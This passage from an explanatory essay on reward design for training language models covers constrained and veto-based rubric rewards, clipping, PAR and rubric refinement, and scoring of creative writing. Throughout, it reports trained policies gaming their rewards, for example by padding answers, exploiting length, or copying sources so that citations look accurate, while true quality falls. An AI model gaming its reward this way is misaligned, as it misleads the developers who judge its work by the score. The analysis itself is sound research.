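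−KL(π, π₀) + Σ μᵢ × (average of rᵢ − θᵢ).

Each μᵢ is a *Lagrange multiplier*, a weight on rᵢ that training adjusts along with the policy. It rises when the average of rᵢ is below its threshold and falls when the average is above it. μᵢ can become negative, and further increases in rᵢ then lower the objective.

Suppose the thresholds are 3 for helpfulness and 2 for tone, and the current averages are 2.4 and 2.5. If each weight changes by a tenth of the gap between the threshold and the average, the weight on helpfulness rises by 0.06 and the weight on tone falls by 0.05. The adjustment repeats until both averages settle at their thresholds, so the developer doesn't have to guess the right weights in advance.

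The hard part is finding the thresholds. Moskovitz and colleagues found that they depend significantly on how the reward models correlate, so it isn't safe to measure each threshold separately. Wang and colleagues object that finding them requires ground-truth judgements of quality. Moskovitz and colleagues also offer a faster version that searches for the thresholds during a single run, but any such search presumably still needs some independent measure of quality.

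The limit also applies only to the average, whereas PAR limits each answer separately. A policy with an average tone score of 2 could give half its users answers that score 0 and the other half answers that score 4.

### Vetoes and complete groups of criteria

A rubric reward already has a maximum, but an answer can still make up for a serious failure by meeting several easy criteria. Rubicon, a training framework built on more than 10,000 rubrics, addresses this in two ways. It gives diminishing returns for excelling in any one dimension, and it allows a failure on a critical criterion to cancel the rest of the reward. A simple formula with both features is

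R = v × Σ wₖ × min(sₖ, cₖ).

Here sₖ is the score on dimension k, cₖ is the level above which a higher score adds nothing to the reward, and wₖ is the weight. The veto v is 0 if the answer fails a critical criterion and 1 otherwise. If the limit on style is 0.8, a style score above 0.8 can't make up for weak content. If flattery triggers the veto, a reply that praises the user's question gets no reward, however good its content is. The veto works like OpenAI's multiplication of safety by helpfulness, but with no partial credit.

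*Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (Bessi, 2025) reports that a Qwen model with about 30 billion parameters improved by 5.2 percentage points on humanities-focused tests after Rubicon training on only 5,000 examples. The model also beat DeepSeek-V3, which is far larger, by 2.4 points on the same tests. But these figures are for the whole system, so we can't tell from them how much the vetoes or the diminishing returns contributed. A veto also works only against failures the rubric's author anticipated.

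ProRubric, the method that *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes, makes every criterion something like a veto within a small group. A language model sorts each prompt's criteria into two to five groups, which follow the stages of a clinical decision, such as ruling out an emergency, choosing tests and deciding what to do next. The reward is

R = Σ Wₖ × (product of all q in group k) / Σ Wₖ,

where Wₖ is the total weight of the group's criteria and each q is 1 if the answer meets that criterion and 0 if not. Every group also has a *failure clause*, which cancels its credit if, for example, the answer delays urgent care. In practice, a judge reads the whole description of a group and gives a single verdict.

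Suppose a group has three criteria, which the policy meets independently with chances of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3. It completes the group, meeting all three, about 24% of the time. Raising the weakest chance by 0.1 adds 8.1 percentage points, while raising one of the others by 0.1 adds only 2.7. As with the log-sigmoid, the policy gains most by improving where it is weakest. An ordinary sum with equal weights would reward both improvements equally.

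The disadvantage is that an answer that fails several criteria may get no credit for improving on one of them. If the policy had a 0.3 chance of meeting each of three criteria independently, it would meet all three less than 3% of the time. When the researchers put all the criteria for a prompt into a single group, about two-thirds of the sets of sampled answers received identical rewards, which GRPO can't learn from.

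The table compares appropriateness, judged by the physicians' criteria, with rubric coverage for Qwen3-4B:

| Reward in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Ordinary sum of criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Same criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One score for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 |

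Partial credit within each group worked about as well as all-or-nothing credit, so strict completion isn't necessary. In all the successful versions, no criterion earns a separate reward. When answering the message about a baby with a fever, the ProRubric model wrote about 5,300 characters, half as many as the model trained on the ordinary sum, and met both of the physicians' criteria.

Appropriateness was still far below its starting value. ProRubric adds the groups' scores together, so an answer can still get a higher reward by including extra material for another group, and the average answer grew from about 3,000 characters to 9,800. Training on example answers from the same dataset, without any reward, gave a higher appropriateness score of 66.3 and similar coverage, but lowered accuracy on medical exam questions by 5.7 points.

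In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards*, Lan, Xiong and colleagues (2026) train on one kind of criterion at a time, such as completeness first and accuracy next, instead of adding the different kinds together. This raised Qwen3-4B's rubric score on medical questions from 0.690 with an ordinary sum to 0.716. While only accuracy is rewarded, completeness can't make up for inaccuracy. But the method sets no ceiling on any quality, and a higher rubric score is weak evidence of better answers.

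### Clipping each criterion

Even when all criteria have equal weights, some can dominate because the judge is more confident about them. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies rewards in which the judge's score is the log-probability of "Yes" minus that of "No". With Mistral-7B as the judge, answers that met a criterion scored about 22 points higher on average than answers that didn't. The standard deviation of this gap across criteria was about 9, so meeting one criterion could be worth more than twice as much as meeting another.

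Rescaling every criterion to give it the same average gap seems like an obvious solution. When Fan and colleagues tried this, using the true labels, the share of groups of answers ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3%. Dividing by a small gap also magnifies the judge's errors on that criterion. They therefore clip the scores instead. They split all the scores for a group of answers into a low cluster and a high cluster, take the medians c₋ and c₊, and use

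R = average over criteria of min(c₊, max(c₋, d)).

Suppose answer A gets 4, 4 and −4 on three criteria, and answer B gets −3, −4 and 12. A meets two criteria and B meets only one, but B has the higher raw average, 1.67 against 1.33, because of the 12. Clipping the scores to the cluster medians, −4 and 4, lowers B's average to −1 and leaves A's at 1.33, so A scores higher.

The method can fail in a group this small. If B's highest score were 20 instead of 12, the best split would put the 20 in a cluster of its own. The limits would then be −3 and 20, and B would win again. Real groups contain more scores, so they are less sensitive to one extreme value.

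Fan and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on writing prompts with GRPO, with three runs for each reward. Before training, the model averaged 43.3 on WritingBench, which is scored from 10 to 100. After training, it averaged 45.8 with the raw scores, 48.5 with an ordinary sigmoid and 52.2 with clipping. The gains in ranking accuracy were usually smaller, and on one test set a stronger judge did slightly better with the raw scores than with clipping (81.6% against 81.0%).

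These limits also move with the policy, since each group of answers gets its own. If every answer improves, or if every answer becomes padded in a way the judge rewards, the limits rise too. So, like clipping to a running mean, the method sets no lasting ceiling. It can still be useful because GRPO only compares answers within a group, and clipping each criterion separately stops one very confident verdict from outweighing several others.

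### Why PAR may have worked

PPO trains a second network, the *critic*, to estimate how much reward a partly written answer will eventually receive. The policy's updates depend on these estimates. Very large and variable rewards make the estimates hard to learn. Fu and colleagues think much of PAR's benefit comes from a more stable critic.

They support this with a proof that if every reward along the way lies between −1 and 1, the variance of the total discounted reward is at most 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount per token. With their γ of 0.999, that limit is a million, so the proof guarantees very little. The measurements are more convincing, since the critic's error was steadier with PAR than with the raw reward.

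PAR made less difference with GRPO, which has no critic, than with PPO. With PPO, Gemma2-9B's win rate fell to zero under the raw reward but stayed stable under PAR. With GRPO, Llama3.1-8B's win rate fell from about 68% to 52% during training under the raw reward and ended near 62% under PAR. Qwen3-4B, also trained with GRPO, ended slightly higher under the raw reward, at 84% against 81% under PAR.

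This pattern fits the critic explanation but doesn't prove it. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which undoes much of the sigmoid's squeezing and might be why PAR helps less. Training with Dr. GRPO, which has neither a critic nor the division, could help separate the two explanations. If PAR worked well there, the critic could not be the full explanation.

The KL penalty may also have contributed. The same penalty is relatively stronger when the reward is between 0 and 1, and Fu and colleagues found that increasing the penalty tenfold also improved the raw reward's win rate. But this is unlikely to be the main reason, because dividing the rewards by their running standard deviation should also have kept them small, and that method won only 0.03% of comparisons.

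### What a limit can't fix

A limit on the total score doesn't control how the policy reaches it. Suppose the invented score from earlier, which adds 0.5 points for every 100 extra words, is capped at 10. The answer that scored 9.3, with small faults in correctness and relevance, can reach the cap if the policy fixes those faults or adds 140 words. If the policy adds the words first, it has no incentive to fix the faults, because doing so no longer raises the score.

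Limiting each quality's contribution separately would help. If length could contribute at most 0.2, the other 0.5 would have to come from correctness and relevance. Separate limits require a separate score for each quality, which a reward model with a single output doesn't provide. PAR's answers were 34% longer than the starting model's, and the reward alone can't show whether the extra text was useful.

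A limit can also be too low. Wang and colleagues warn that if the reference is too low, the reward levels off while the policy still has a lot to learn. PAR has this problem if the starting model is weak. An answer with a centred reward of 4 already gets 0.98, and another point adds only 0.01, even if the answer now explains much more clearly how an overdose damages the liver.

The natural limit on the reward for a bounded quality is that quality's ceiling, but for an open-ended quality the limit has to depend on how far the developer can trust the reward model. In Fu and colleagues' tests, the reward model's estimated chance of winning matched DeepSeek-V3's verdicts fairly well up to about 0.8, or a centred reward of 1.4, and less well above that. PAR leaves only 0.2 of its reward for this unreliable range. If a reward model stayed accurate at higher rewards, the same formula would discard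 useful information.

Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR did little to improve the peak win rate during training. Its main advantage was that the win rate stayed high for longer, so a developer who stopped training somewhat late would lose less. The win rate was also still high when PAR's reward began to level off, and the researchers recommend using that plateau as a signal to stop.

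## Rubrics refined to tell excellent answers from great ones

A rubric reward can also level off because the answers meet every criterion, even though some are clearly better than others. The saturation argument's second premise, that the measured ceilings are the real ones, is then false. The developer should improve the rubric instead of stopping or capping the reward.

Answers do reach the maximum rubric score in practice. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) examined groups of answers that all received the same rubric score, which give GRPO no training signal. In almost all of these groups, the answers had met every criterion rather than failed every one.

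### Why mistakes about the best answers cost most

Zhang, Wang and colleagues argue in *Chasing the Tail* (2025) that a scorer's mistakes about the best answers do far more damage than mistakes about the rest. As in the proof about sycophancy, ideal training with a KL penalty weights each answer by e^(r/β). With β = 0.2, an answer that scores 1.0 gets a weight of e⁵, or 148, and one that scores 0.5 gets e^2.5, or 12.2, so the first counts about 12 times as much.

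In their theorem, true quality is an answer's rank among the starting model's answers, so an answer of quality 0.9 is better than 90% of them. A function f turns true quality into a score. It may put answers in the wrong order, but the scores must still be spread evenly between 0 and 1. The KL divergence then depends only on β, and the trained policy's win rate against the starting model is

∫₀¹ f⁻¹(u) e^(u/β) du / [β(e^(1/β) − 1)],

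where f⁻¹(u) is the true quality of an answer with score u. This is a weighted average of true quality, with weights that grow exponentially with the score.

The table applies the formula to a scorer that ranks half of the answers in exactly the wrong order. A smaller β means stronger training.

| Scorer's mistake | Win rate, β = 0.2 | Win rate, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.7% | 95.0% |
| Worst half in reverse order | 79.2% | 95.0% |
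| Best half in reverse order | 63.2% | 55.0% |

With β = 0.2, the mistake causes a loss of 17.5 points in the best half and 1.4 in the worst half, again a ratio of about 12. When the best half is in reverse order, stronger training raises the average score from 0.81 to 0.95 but lowers the win rate from 63% to 55%.

A saturated rubric gives the best answers equal scores instead of reversing their order. The theorem doesn't cover ties, but their effect is easy to work out. If every answer in the best half had the same top score, strong training would bring the win rate to about 75% and leave it there. The policy would miss a possible improvement, but the ties alone wouldn't make it worse.

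The theorem also assumes that two equally good answers always get the same score. This excludes the case most important to the saturation argument, where padding raises the score but leaves quality unchanged. So the theorem gives a good reason to rank the best answers carefully, but a developer can't use it to determine why a particular score rose.

### Comparing the top two answers

To make a rubric more accurate at the top, Zhang and colleagues refine it before training begins. GPT-4.1 first writes a rubric from the prompt alone, with weights from 1 to 3. Then, for each round of refinement:

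1. A model scores a pool of candidate answers with the current rubric.
2. The program takes the two answers with the highest scores.
3. GPT-4.1 looks for what separates them and adds, rewrites, splits or deletes criteria accordingly.

The candidates came from stronger models than the one being trained, because a weak model rarely writes an excellent answer. "Good" pairs came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and "great" pairs from the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. The most varied pool contained answers from 16 leading models.

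One example is a question about a girl with pain at the inner corner of her eye, chills, double vision and a swollen optic disc. Two answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro both diagnose a blood clot in the cavernous sinus, a large vein behind the eye, and both score 18 out of 20. The refined rubric adds a 2-point criterion for calling for urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, which only the first answer does. The first answer also gets a point for noting that the clot can affect other nerves. It now scores 25 out of 27, and the second scores 22.

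The imaging criterion improves the rubric, since a doctor needs to confirm such a dangerous diagnosis quickly. The answers had tied because the earlier rubric didn't cover imaging, not because both were complete.

The scoring of this example is less convincing. As printed, the first answer mentions no other affected nerves and doesn't link the eye pain to an infection, yet it gets credit for both. The paper may have shortened the answers. If it didn't, the first answer's total should be 21, and the second answer would score higher.

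### Results from the initial rubric to the refined one

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base, a small model without instruction training, on 5,000 prompts for each dataset. During training, GPT-4.1-mini checked the model's answers against the criteria. GPT-4.1 then compared the trained model's answers to 1,000 new prompts with those of Qwen3-8B, the finished model of the same size.

| Training | Win rate, general | Win rate, health | HealthBench |
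|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 5.2% | 10.8% | 0.172 |
| Example answers, no reward | 35.9% | 25.8% | 0.300 |
| Initial rubric | 31.3% | 21.7% | 0.300 |
| Refined on one good pair | 33.5% | 22.4% | 0.291 |
| Refined on one great pair | 36.8% | 26.5% | 0.316 |
| Refined on four great pairs | 38.7% | 31.4% | 0.335 |
| Refined on four great, diverse pairs | 39.7% | 34.4% | 0.351 |

A revised version of the paper added finance, where the win rate rose from 37.2% with the initial rubric to 49.6% with the most refined one. The best evidence for the method is that better pairs gave better results when every rubric had the same author. In health, a single good pair hardly helped, and the HealthBench score fell slightly.

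Refining the rubric on four diverse pairs also delayed over-optimization. In longer health runs, the win rate began to fall after about 160 steps with this rubric, compared with about 60 for the initial rubric or one refined on a single pair. The training reward rose similarly in all of these runs, so a developer watching only the reward couldn't have told them apart. The finance runs followed a similar pattern in win rate and on PRBench-Finance, a test with expert-written rubrics.

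The policy still had plenty of room for ordinary improvement throughout this training. A win rate of 50% would only mean that it was as good as Qwen3-8B, and no version reached 50%. The saturated answers in this study came from the frontier models that supplied the pairs. The results therefore show that a better rubric trains a better small model, but not what would happen to a policy whose own answers already met every sensible criterion.

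### One model as author and judge

GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged which answers won. Zhang and colleagues chose this so that disagreement between the rubric writer and the judge couldn't obscure the effect of the candidate answers. But a policy could then win more often by learning GPT-4.1's preferences. This is a weaker objection to the improvement than to the win rates themselves, because GPT-4.1 also wrote the initial rubric, but each round of refinement could still add a little more of GPT-4.1's preferences to the rubric.

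In another of the paper's experiments, the team added pairs of Gemini answers to the training data of an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model. The policy's win rate in health, as decided by the judge, rose from 26.8% to 30.7%, but its HealthBench score stayed at about 0.303. The team suspects that the reward model had learned superficial features that a language-model judge rates highly.

Both measures rose with refined rubrics, which is reassuring, but HealthBench isn't a fully independent check because it also scores answers against rubrics. In the experiments with fixed medical rubrics, its coverage score rose while answers became less appropriate. A blind comparison by doctors would be better evidence than either measure.

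The rubrics' accuracy is also hard to interpret. On pairs of answers from Qwen3-8B, the initial rubric agreed with GPT-4.1's preference 40.3% of the time and the most refined one 47.9%. These figures count every tie as a mistake, so they can be below 50% even if a rubric is usually right when it favors one answer. But agreement would also rise if ties were broken at random. If refinement did this for 15% of pairs, about half of the new results would be correct by luck, and agreement would rise by about 7.5 points. Random tie-breaking wouldn't produce a better policy, though, so the training results are stronger evidence here.

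### What the new criteria reward

If the difference between two great answers is mostly style, a refined rubric would teach exactly the secondary and spurious features that the saturation argument predicts. Zhang and colleagues sorted the health criteria into 20 types and printed an example of each. Here are nine of them, sorted by how much they matter to the question:

| Question | Criterion | Kind |
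|---|---|---|
| Fluids for a dehydrated infant | Gives 180 mL an hour for one hour, then 84 mL an hour | Primary |
| Patient in a stupor after suicide attempts | Recommends admission to hospital | Primary |
| Child with a white cell count of 2,700 | Recognises that the count is low | Primary |
| When to clamp the umbilical cord | Names an organisation behind the guideline | Secondary |
| Child with eczema | Separates diagnosis, reasoning and alternatives | Secondary |
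| Test for a sewer worker with fever | Stays concise and leaves out unrelated treatment | Secondary |
| Child with eye cancer | Says when to fit an artificial eye | Secondary |
| Chromosome behind Down syndrome | Recommends a genetic test to confirm it | Spurious |
| Main risk factor for a stroke | Avoids direct advice and adds a disclaimer | Spurious |

Some of these are debatable. The disclaimer is unnecessary for what looks like an exam question, but "seek emergency care" would be the most important sentence in a reply to someone having a stroke. The genetic test is good medical practice, but the question only asks which abnormality is responsible.

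Only about five of the 20 examples concern presentation or caution rather than medical content, and one of those asks for brevity. Similarly, in the paper's list of refinements, 2.1% are about structure or formatting and 0.5% are about tone. The samples therefore give little support to the suspicion that refinement mainly finds differences in style, although the researchers chose which samples to show. The largest group of refinements, at 16.7%, requires explicit statements or justifications, which could mean a missing step in the reasoning or just a preferred wording.

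Unrequested content is the more serious worry. "Trisomy 21" is a complete answer to the Down syndrome question, but the criterion gives a higher score to a response that adds something the question didn't ask for. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026) found a similar tendency in rubrics learned from experts' comments. Refining the rubrics repeatedly mainly made them cover more of the important criteria, but in some domains it also added more criteria that were excessive or inappropriate.

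Better presentation can also make an answer more useful. In *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement* (2026), the points experts repeatedly raised about model answers included depth, brevity, clear headings, and summary tables for executives. A table that helps someone make a decision is a real improvement, though a smaller one than a correct figure.

### When the top two answers are equally good

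The refinement algorithm doesn't check whether the answers can still be improved. GPT-4.1 is told that the current rubric isn't good enough to separate high-quality answers, and that a model should fail about half of the criteria in a good rubric. It isn't given the option of reporting that two answers are equally good. If both answers are already as good as they can be on the quality the rubric is meant to measure, any criterion that separates them must measure something else.

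Suppose the paracetamol rubric checks only for the right dose, so an answer that gives just the dose ties with one that adds a warning about cold remedies. A first round of refinement would add a criterion for the warning, a clear improvement. A second might compare two answers that both include the warning, one of which also explains how an overdose damages the liver, and add a criterion for that explanation. By the fifth or sixth round, the remaining difference could be a list of brand names. A difficult diagnosis would probably allow more useful rounds than a question about a dose, but the algorithm treats both the same way.

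*Rubricon* (2026) reports that a new criterion against promoting brands of anaesthetic unfairly lowered the score of a GPT-5.2 answer that had only mentioned Xylocaine as another name for lidocaine. *Rubricon* therefore prunes the rubric after each round of additions, removing misleading criteria and those that every answer meets.

Comparison can also make a rubric less sensitive to style. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) tested whether rubrics would score a concise answer above a worse one that was longer or had more formatting. The extra length or formatting generally made the rubrics less accurate, most of all on chat and safety prompts. Accuracy fell less for rubrics that a model had tested against alternative answers. So the weakness may come more from accepting every difference between two answers than from comparing them.

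### Renewing the rubric during training

A rubric written before training can't cover everything the policy will learn to do. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces OnlineRubrics, the method that Ryu and colleagues compared with FORK. For each prompt, it compares eight answers from the current policy with eight from an earlier version. Another model turns the differences into criteria, or returns an empty list if it finds nothing worth adding. Rezaei and colleagues prove that the error in the training update is at most proportional to the total weight of the criteria that the rubric omits. The proof assumes that the added criteria belong to the true ones, so it doesn't cover bad additions.

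Before training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct won 30.0% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, a general test of following instructions. It won 46.4% after training with a fixed, human-written rubric and 55.0% after training with OnlineRubrics. Adjusted for length, the win rates were 28.2% before training, 28.0% with the fixed rubric and 30.4% with OnlineRubrics. The adjustment therefore eliminates the fixed rubric's gain and reduces OnlineRubrics' lead over it from 8.6 points to 2.4.

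One of Rezaei and colleagues' own examples shows how a difference between two answers can mislead. A user asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and both answers say that the gas turns limewater milky. One answer adds that this reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, and Rezaei and colleagues present that claim as a good quality that the rubric overlooks. But sulphur dioxide also turns limewater milky, so a criterion for this claim would reward an error.

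Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, used renewed rubrics to train a small model that searches the web and writes research reports with citations. At each step, a language model reads several reports by the model being trained, along with the material found for them, and writes new criteria for their strengths and weaknesses. Some of these criteria penalise tricks, such as copying sources word for word to make the citations look accurate. When trained without the new criteria, the model scored up to 2 points lower on average across three benchmarks, and the gap widened over time. This is what you would expect if a fixed rubric becomes less able to separate the answers as the model improves.

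Their program drops any new criterion on which all the answers score the same, and keeps those whose scores have the largest standard deviation. This favours criteria that separate the answers, whether or not those criteria are important. For example, if 8 of 16 answers use clear headings and 15 of 16 avoid a dangerous error, the heading criterion would rank higher, because its standard deviation is 0.5 and the error criterion's is 0.24. The original criteria stay in use throughout, which limits the danger if they cover such errors. Shao and colleagues found that a higher training reward didn't necessarily mean better benchmark results.

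Changing the rubric makes the training score harder to interpret. In the example of the girl with eye pain, refining the rubric lowered the second answer's score from 0.90 to 0.81, although the answer was unchanged. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, warns that apparent progress under changing rubrics may come from the new standard rather than from better answers. The assumption of fixed weights no longer holds, so a developer would have to grade the old and new answers with the same rubric to tell whether the answers had improved.

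*RARE* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing two copies of the same partly trained scriptwriting model on the same fixed evaluation. One copy continued training with the old rubric and the other with a revised one. The copy with the revised rubric led by 0.12 points after 5 steps and by 0.79 after 20. A developer could also test the model that revises the rubric by giving it pairs of answers that experts consider equally good. If it still proposed new criteria for most pairs, some of the room for improvement it finds in other answers would probably not be real.

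## Creative writing, where no ceiling is evident

As a developer refines a rubric for a question about a dose, the remaining differences between answers soon stop mattering. That seems less likely with fiction. Nobody knows what the best possible short story looks like, so literary merit fits the definition of an open-ended dimension.

Experiments can't prove that creative writing has no ceiling, but they can test whether readers still find work better than the current best, whether they agree on which work that is, and whether they prefer it for reasons other than length or ornament. If all three are true, a literary score could keep rising because the writing keeps improving, and the fifth premise of the saturation argument would be false for creative writing prompts.

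### Trained writers against language models

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked 28 writers from leading MFA programmes to imitate 50 award-winning authors, such as Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. The MFA, or Master of Fine Arts, is the highest US degree in creative writing. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now old models, received the same instructions and the same 20 sample passages by each author.

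Readers then compared pairs of excerpts of up to 450 words, one by a person and one by a model, without knowing which was which. The readers were the 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated people from an online panel. In a second condition, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on the complete works of each of 30 living authors, leaving out the passages that writers had to recreate in the test.

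| Readers | Model | Chose the model's excerpt as better written | Agreement (κ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MFA-trained | Prompted | About 27% | 0.41 |
| General | Prompted | About 57% | 0.08 |
| MFA-trained | Fine-tuned | 58% | 0.67 |
| General | Fine-tuned | 70% | 0.12 |

The paper gives the first two results as odds ratios, 0.13 and 1.82. Exactly one excerpt in each pair wins, so each ratio is the square of the odds that a reader chose the model's excerpt. The square root of 0.13 is 0.36, and odds of 0.36 to 1 are a 27% chance. The same conversion reproduces the paper's 58% and 70%. The paper describes a "six- to eight-fold" preference for human writing, but on quality, MFA-trained readers chose the human excerpt a little under three times as often as the model's.

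κ is 0 when readers agree no more than they would by chance, and 1 when they always agree. If choices split evenly between the two excerpts, two readers agree (1 + κ)/2 of the time. That is about 70% for MFA-trained readers of the prompted excerpts and 54% for general readers, which is barely better than tossing a coin.

The MFA-trained readers therefore ranked the trained writers above the prompted models, and the fine-tuned models above the trained writers. The fine-tuned models' lead is modest, with a 95% confidence interval from about 52% to 63%. Readers also didn't compare the fine-tuned models' excerpts with the famous authors' own passages for quality. So the study gives good evidence that writing can be better than a talented MFA writer's, but it didn't test whether anything can surpass the best authors.

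The experts don't seem to have been rewarding ornament. The more confidently an AI detector flagged an excerpt by a prompted model, the less likely they were to choose it. The density of clichés accounted for 16.4% of this effect, and three measured features of style together accounted for 25.4%. After fine-tuning, the contribution of clichés was close to zero. Most of what the experts responded to remains unexplained. Length could have had little effect, because everyone had the same limit.

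### Reward models for fiction

A developer can't ask novelists to judge every answer during training, so a reward model has to learn their preferences or someone else's. In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) paired stories from a Reddit forum and treated the one with more upvotes as better. The longer story won in 65% of the original pairs. They removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often, then trained reward models on the remaining 43,827. The best models picked the winner in 78% of 2,480 new pairs. When they trained a small model without this balancing, its accuracy levelled off at 70% and it strongly preferred the longer story. A model could therefore use length as a shortcut, but it could also learn something else from the votes.

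To find out what that was, Fein and colleagues read 50 pairs themselves. Winning stories often had an unexpected twist or surprising humour, while many losing ones felt dry. Even the losing stories only occasionally had grammatical errors or were incoherent. Most stories seem to have reached the ceiling on bounded qualities like grammar and coherence, so readers chose between them on other qualities that matter to a story.

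A harder test used new stories by GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. For each of 40 prompts, the reward model rated 64 stories, and 46 people compared the ones rated best and worst. They chose the story rated best 57% of the time and the one rated worst 41% of the time, a small lead for stories at opposite ends of the model's ratings.

However, disagreement among readers limits how well any scorer can do. If choices split evenly overall, no scorer can match individual readers' choices more often than (1 + √κ)/2, where κ is the agreement between readers. At the agreement levels found for the prompted excerpts, that limit is 64% for general readers and 82% for MFA-trained ones. If the 46 people disagreed as much as the general readers did, 57% was not far below the best possible result.

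There is clearer evidence from professional writers that a higher score means better writing, at least within the range tested. In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) trained a scorer on paragraphs by language models and experts' edits of those paragraphs. They generated 20 edited versions of each of 100 drafts and used the scorer to select the best. Nine professional writers, working without a rubric, ranked the selected edit, a random edit and the original draft. The average ranks were 1.58, 2.09 and 2.26 respectively, where 1 is best. An individual writer preferred the higher-scoring text only 55% of the time when the scores differed by half a point or less, but 80% of the time when they differed by more than three points.

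The same scorer's 74% accuracy across five sets of writing comparisons is less informative. On one set, which paired people's writing with a model's, it scored 99.8%, but a commercial AI detector scored 100%. On pairs written entirely by people, the scorer's accuracy was 67.3%. Part of its success therefore came from recognising machine prose, which would be little help in judging which of two good novelists is better.

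Ying, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, are more pessimistic about scalar scores. They collected 1,800 pairs of English and Chinese texts, screened to remove factual and serious grammatical errors. On average, four ordinary reward models picked the preferred text only 52.7% of the time. A model that wrote out its reasoning first reached 81.8% in English, and the team concludes that this reasoning may be necessary.

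That conclusion seems too strong. Two other models that reasoned first scored only 56.8% and 62.5% in English. In *LitBench*, adding written reasoning lowered accuracy to 72%, and ordinary reward models did well after training on stories. Training data probably matters more than whether the model outputs a single number. Ying and colleagues also describe their pairs as matched for length, yet the preferred English texts averaged 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840, so length may have influenced the ratings.

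### Rubrics with a top mark and ratings without one

The annotators in *Beyond Correctness* scored each text from 0 to 3, where 3 meant creative writing fit for publication. The preferred English texts averaged 2.91, so a masterpiece by a later model could score only 0.09 above that average.

A reward model can have the same limit. For one version of its scorer, *AI-Slop to AI-Polish* added passages by five award-winning authors to the training data and gave each passage a 10. That is also the highest score the model can give, so the researchers' choice of label leaves no way to score a text as better than those passages.

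Scores based on direct comparisons between texts have no maximum. An Elo rating, which comes from chess, is a Bradley-Terry score in different units, where a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning. A model that beats its predecessor 64% of the time is rated 100 points higher, and a successor that beats that model equally often is rated another 100 points higher, even if a rubric would give all three full marks.

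According to Codesota's *EQ-Bench Creative Writing Benchmark v3*, a third-party description, the benchmark uses a language model to score 96 pieces of writing against a rubric and then to compare models in pairs. The pairwise stage is meant to better separate the strongest models, and it uses a rating system related to Elo that also accounts for the margin of each win. EQ-Bench also calculates Elo scores from pairwise comparisons for its test of emotional intelligence.

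*UniCreative* (2026) gives other reasons to prefer comparisons, arguing that they suit human intuition better, vary less with the difficulty of the prompt and are less open to padding. Comparisons can still reward length, however, and the Arena's pairwise votes needed style control to correct for it. The judge may also compare texts poorly. Surge AI, which has a rival leaderboard, reports that EQ-Bench's scoring of creative writing agreed with expert writers as little as 43% of the time.

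An unlimited rating also doesn't prove that the quality is unlimited. A series of models could have quality 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on, approaching 1 but never reaching it. If a judge compares each model only with the one before and picks the better one 91% of the time, every new model gains about 400 points. The ratings rise forever while the remaining improvement shrinks towards zero. The ratings would also keep rising if each model simply wrote longer stories than the last and the judge liked long stories.

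Elo points measure how reliably a judge prefers one text to another, not how much better the preferred text is. A model that wins 99% of its comparisons leads by about 800 points whether its stories are far better or just slightly better every time.

### Pushing a score past its examples

A literary score can keep rising usefully only if the scorer still works on writing better than any in its training data. Hager, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Extrapolative Sequence Transformations from Markov Chains*, tested a simpler version of this problem on Yelp reviews of restaurants and shops. They trained a scorer on reviews with two to four stars, then used it to guide how reviews were rewritten towards one or five stars.

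The researchers' program hid some words in a review, had a language model fill the gaps, and used the score to decide whether to keep the result. It repeated this hundreds of times, with a penalty for changing too many words. The researchers then trained a second model on the first version and the best version of each review to make the whole change in one step.

A separate scorer, trained on reviews with all five ratings, evaluated the results. The team measured fluency by the median change in perplexity. Perplexity is higher when a language model assigns lower probability to the words in a text.

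| Method | Reached five stars or one star | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated search, 496 steps | 80.9% | 0.746% |
| Trained rewriter, one step | 73.4% | 0.132% |
| Best earlier method | 61.0% | Not reported |

The scorer was therefore useful beyond its examples, and the fluency measure hardly changed. The rewritten reviews are less impressive. One original described a good local bar with average wings and three-dollar Coronas on Wednesdays. The positive rewrite called it a "really amazing club" with amazing drinks and "a special beer special for specials every Wednesday", and left out the wings, the brand and the price. A negative rewrite of a park review complained about the food.

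In these samples, the text gained strong words of praise or blame and often lost information. This was a success by the experiment's standard, which was sentiment rather than literary quality. A review's star rating doesn't measure how well the review is written, and it has a known ceiling of five stars.

This probably happened because the scorer learned what separated four-star reviews from two-star ones, and the search produced more of it. A scorer for fiction could do the same. If it learned from Reddit votes that a twist improves a story, it might reward a story with six twists, even though its training examples contained no evidence about such stories.

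Extrapolation can also lead to a real improvement. In another experiment, Hager and colleagues trained a scorer on protein variants whose stability measure was no better than −4, where lower values mean greater stability. Their trained model produced variants below −7 in 46.4% of cases, compared with 0.5% for the search that supplied its training data. A separate program that calculates protein stability confirmed this, though nobody made the proteins in a laboratory. Fiction has no such program, so the nearest equivalent is a panel of readers whose choices didn't train the scorer.

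### One scale or many tastes

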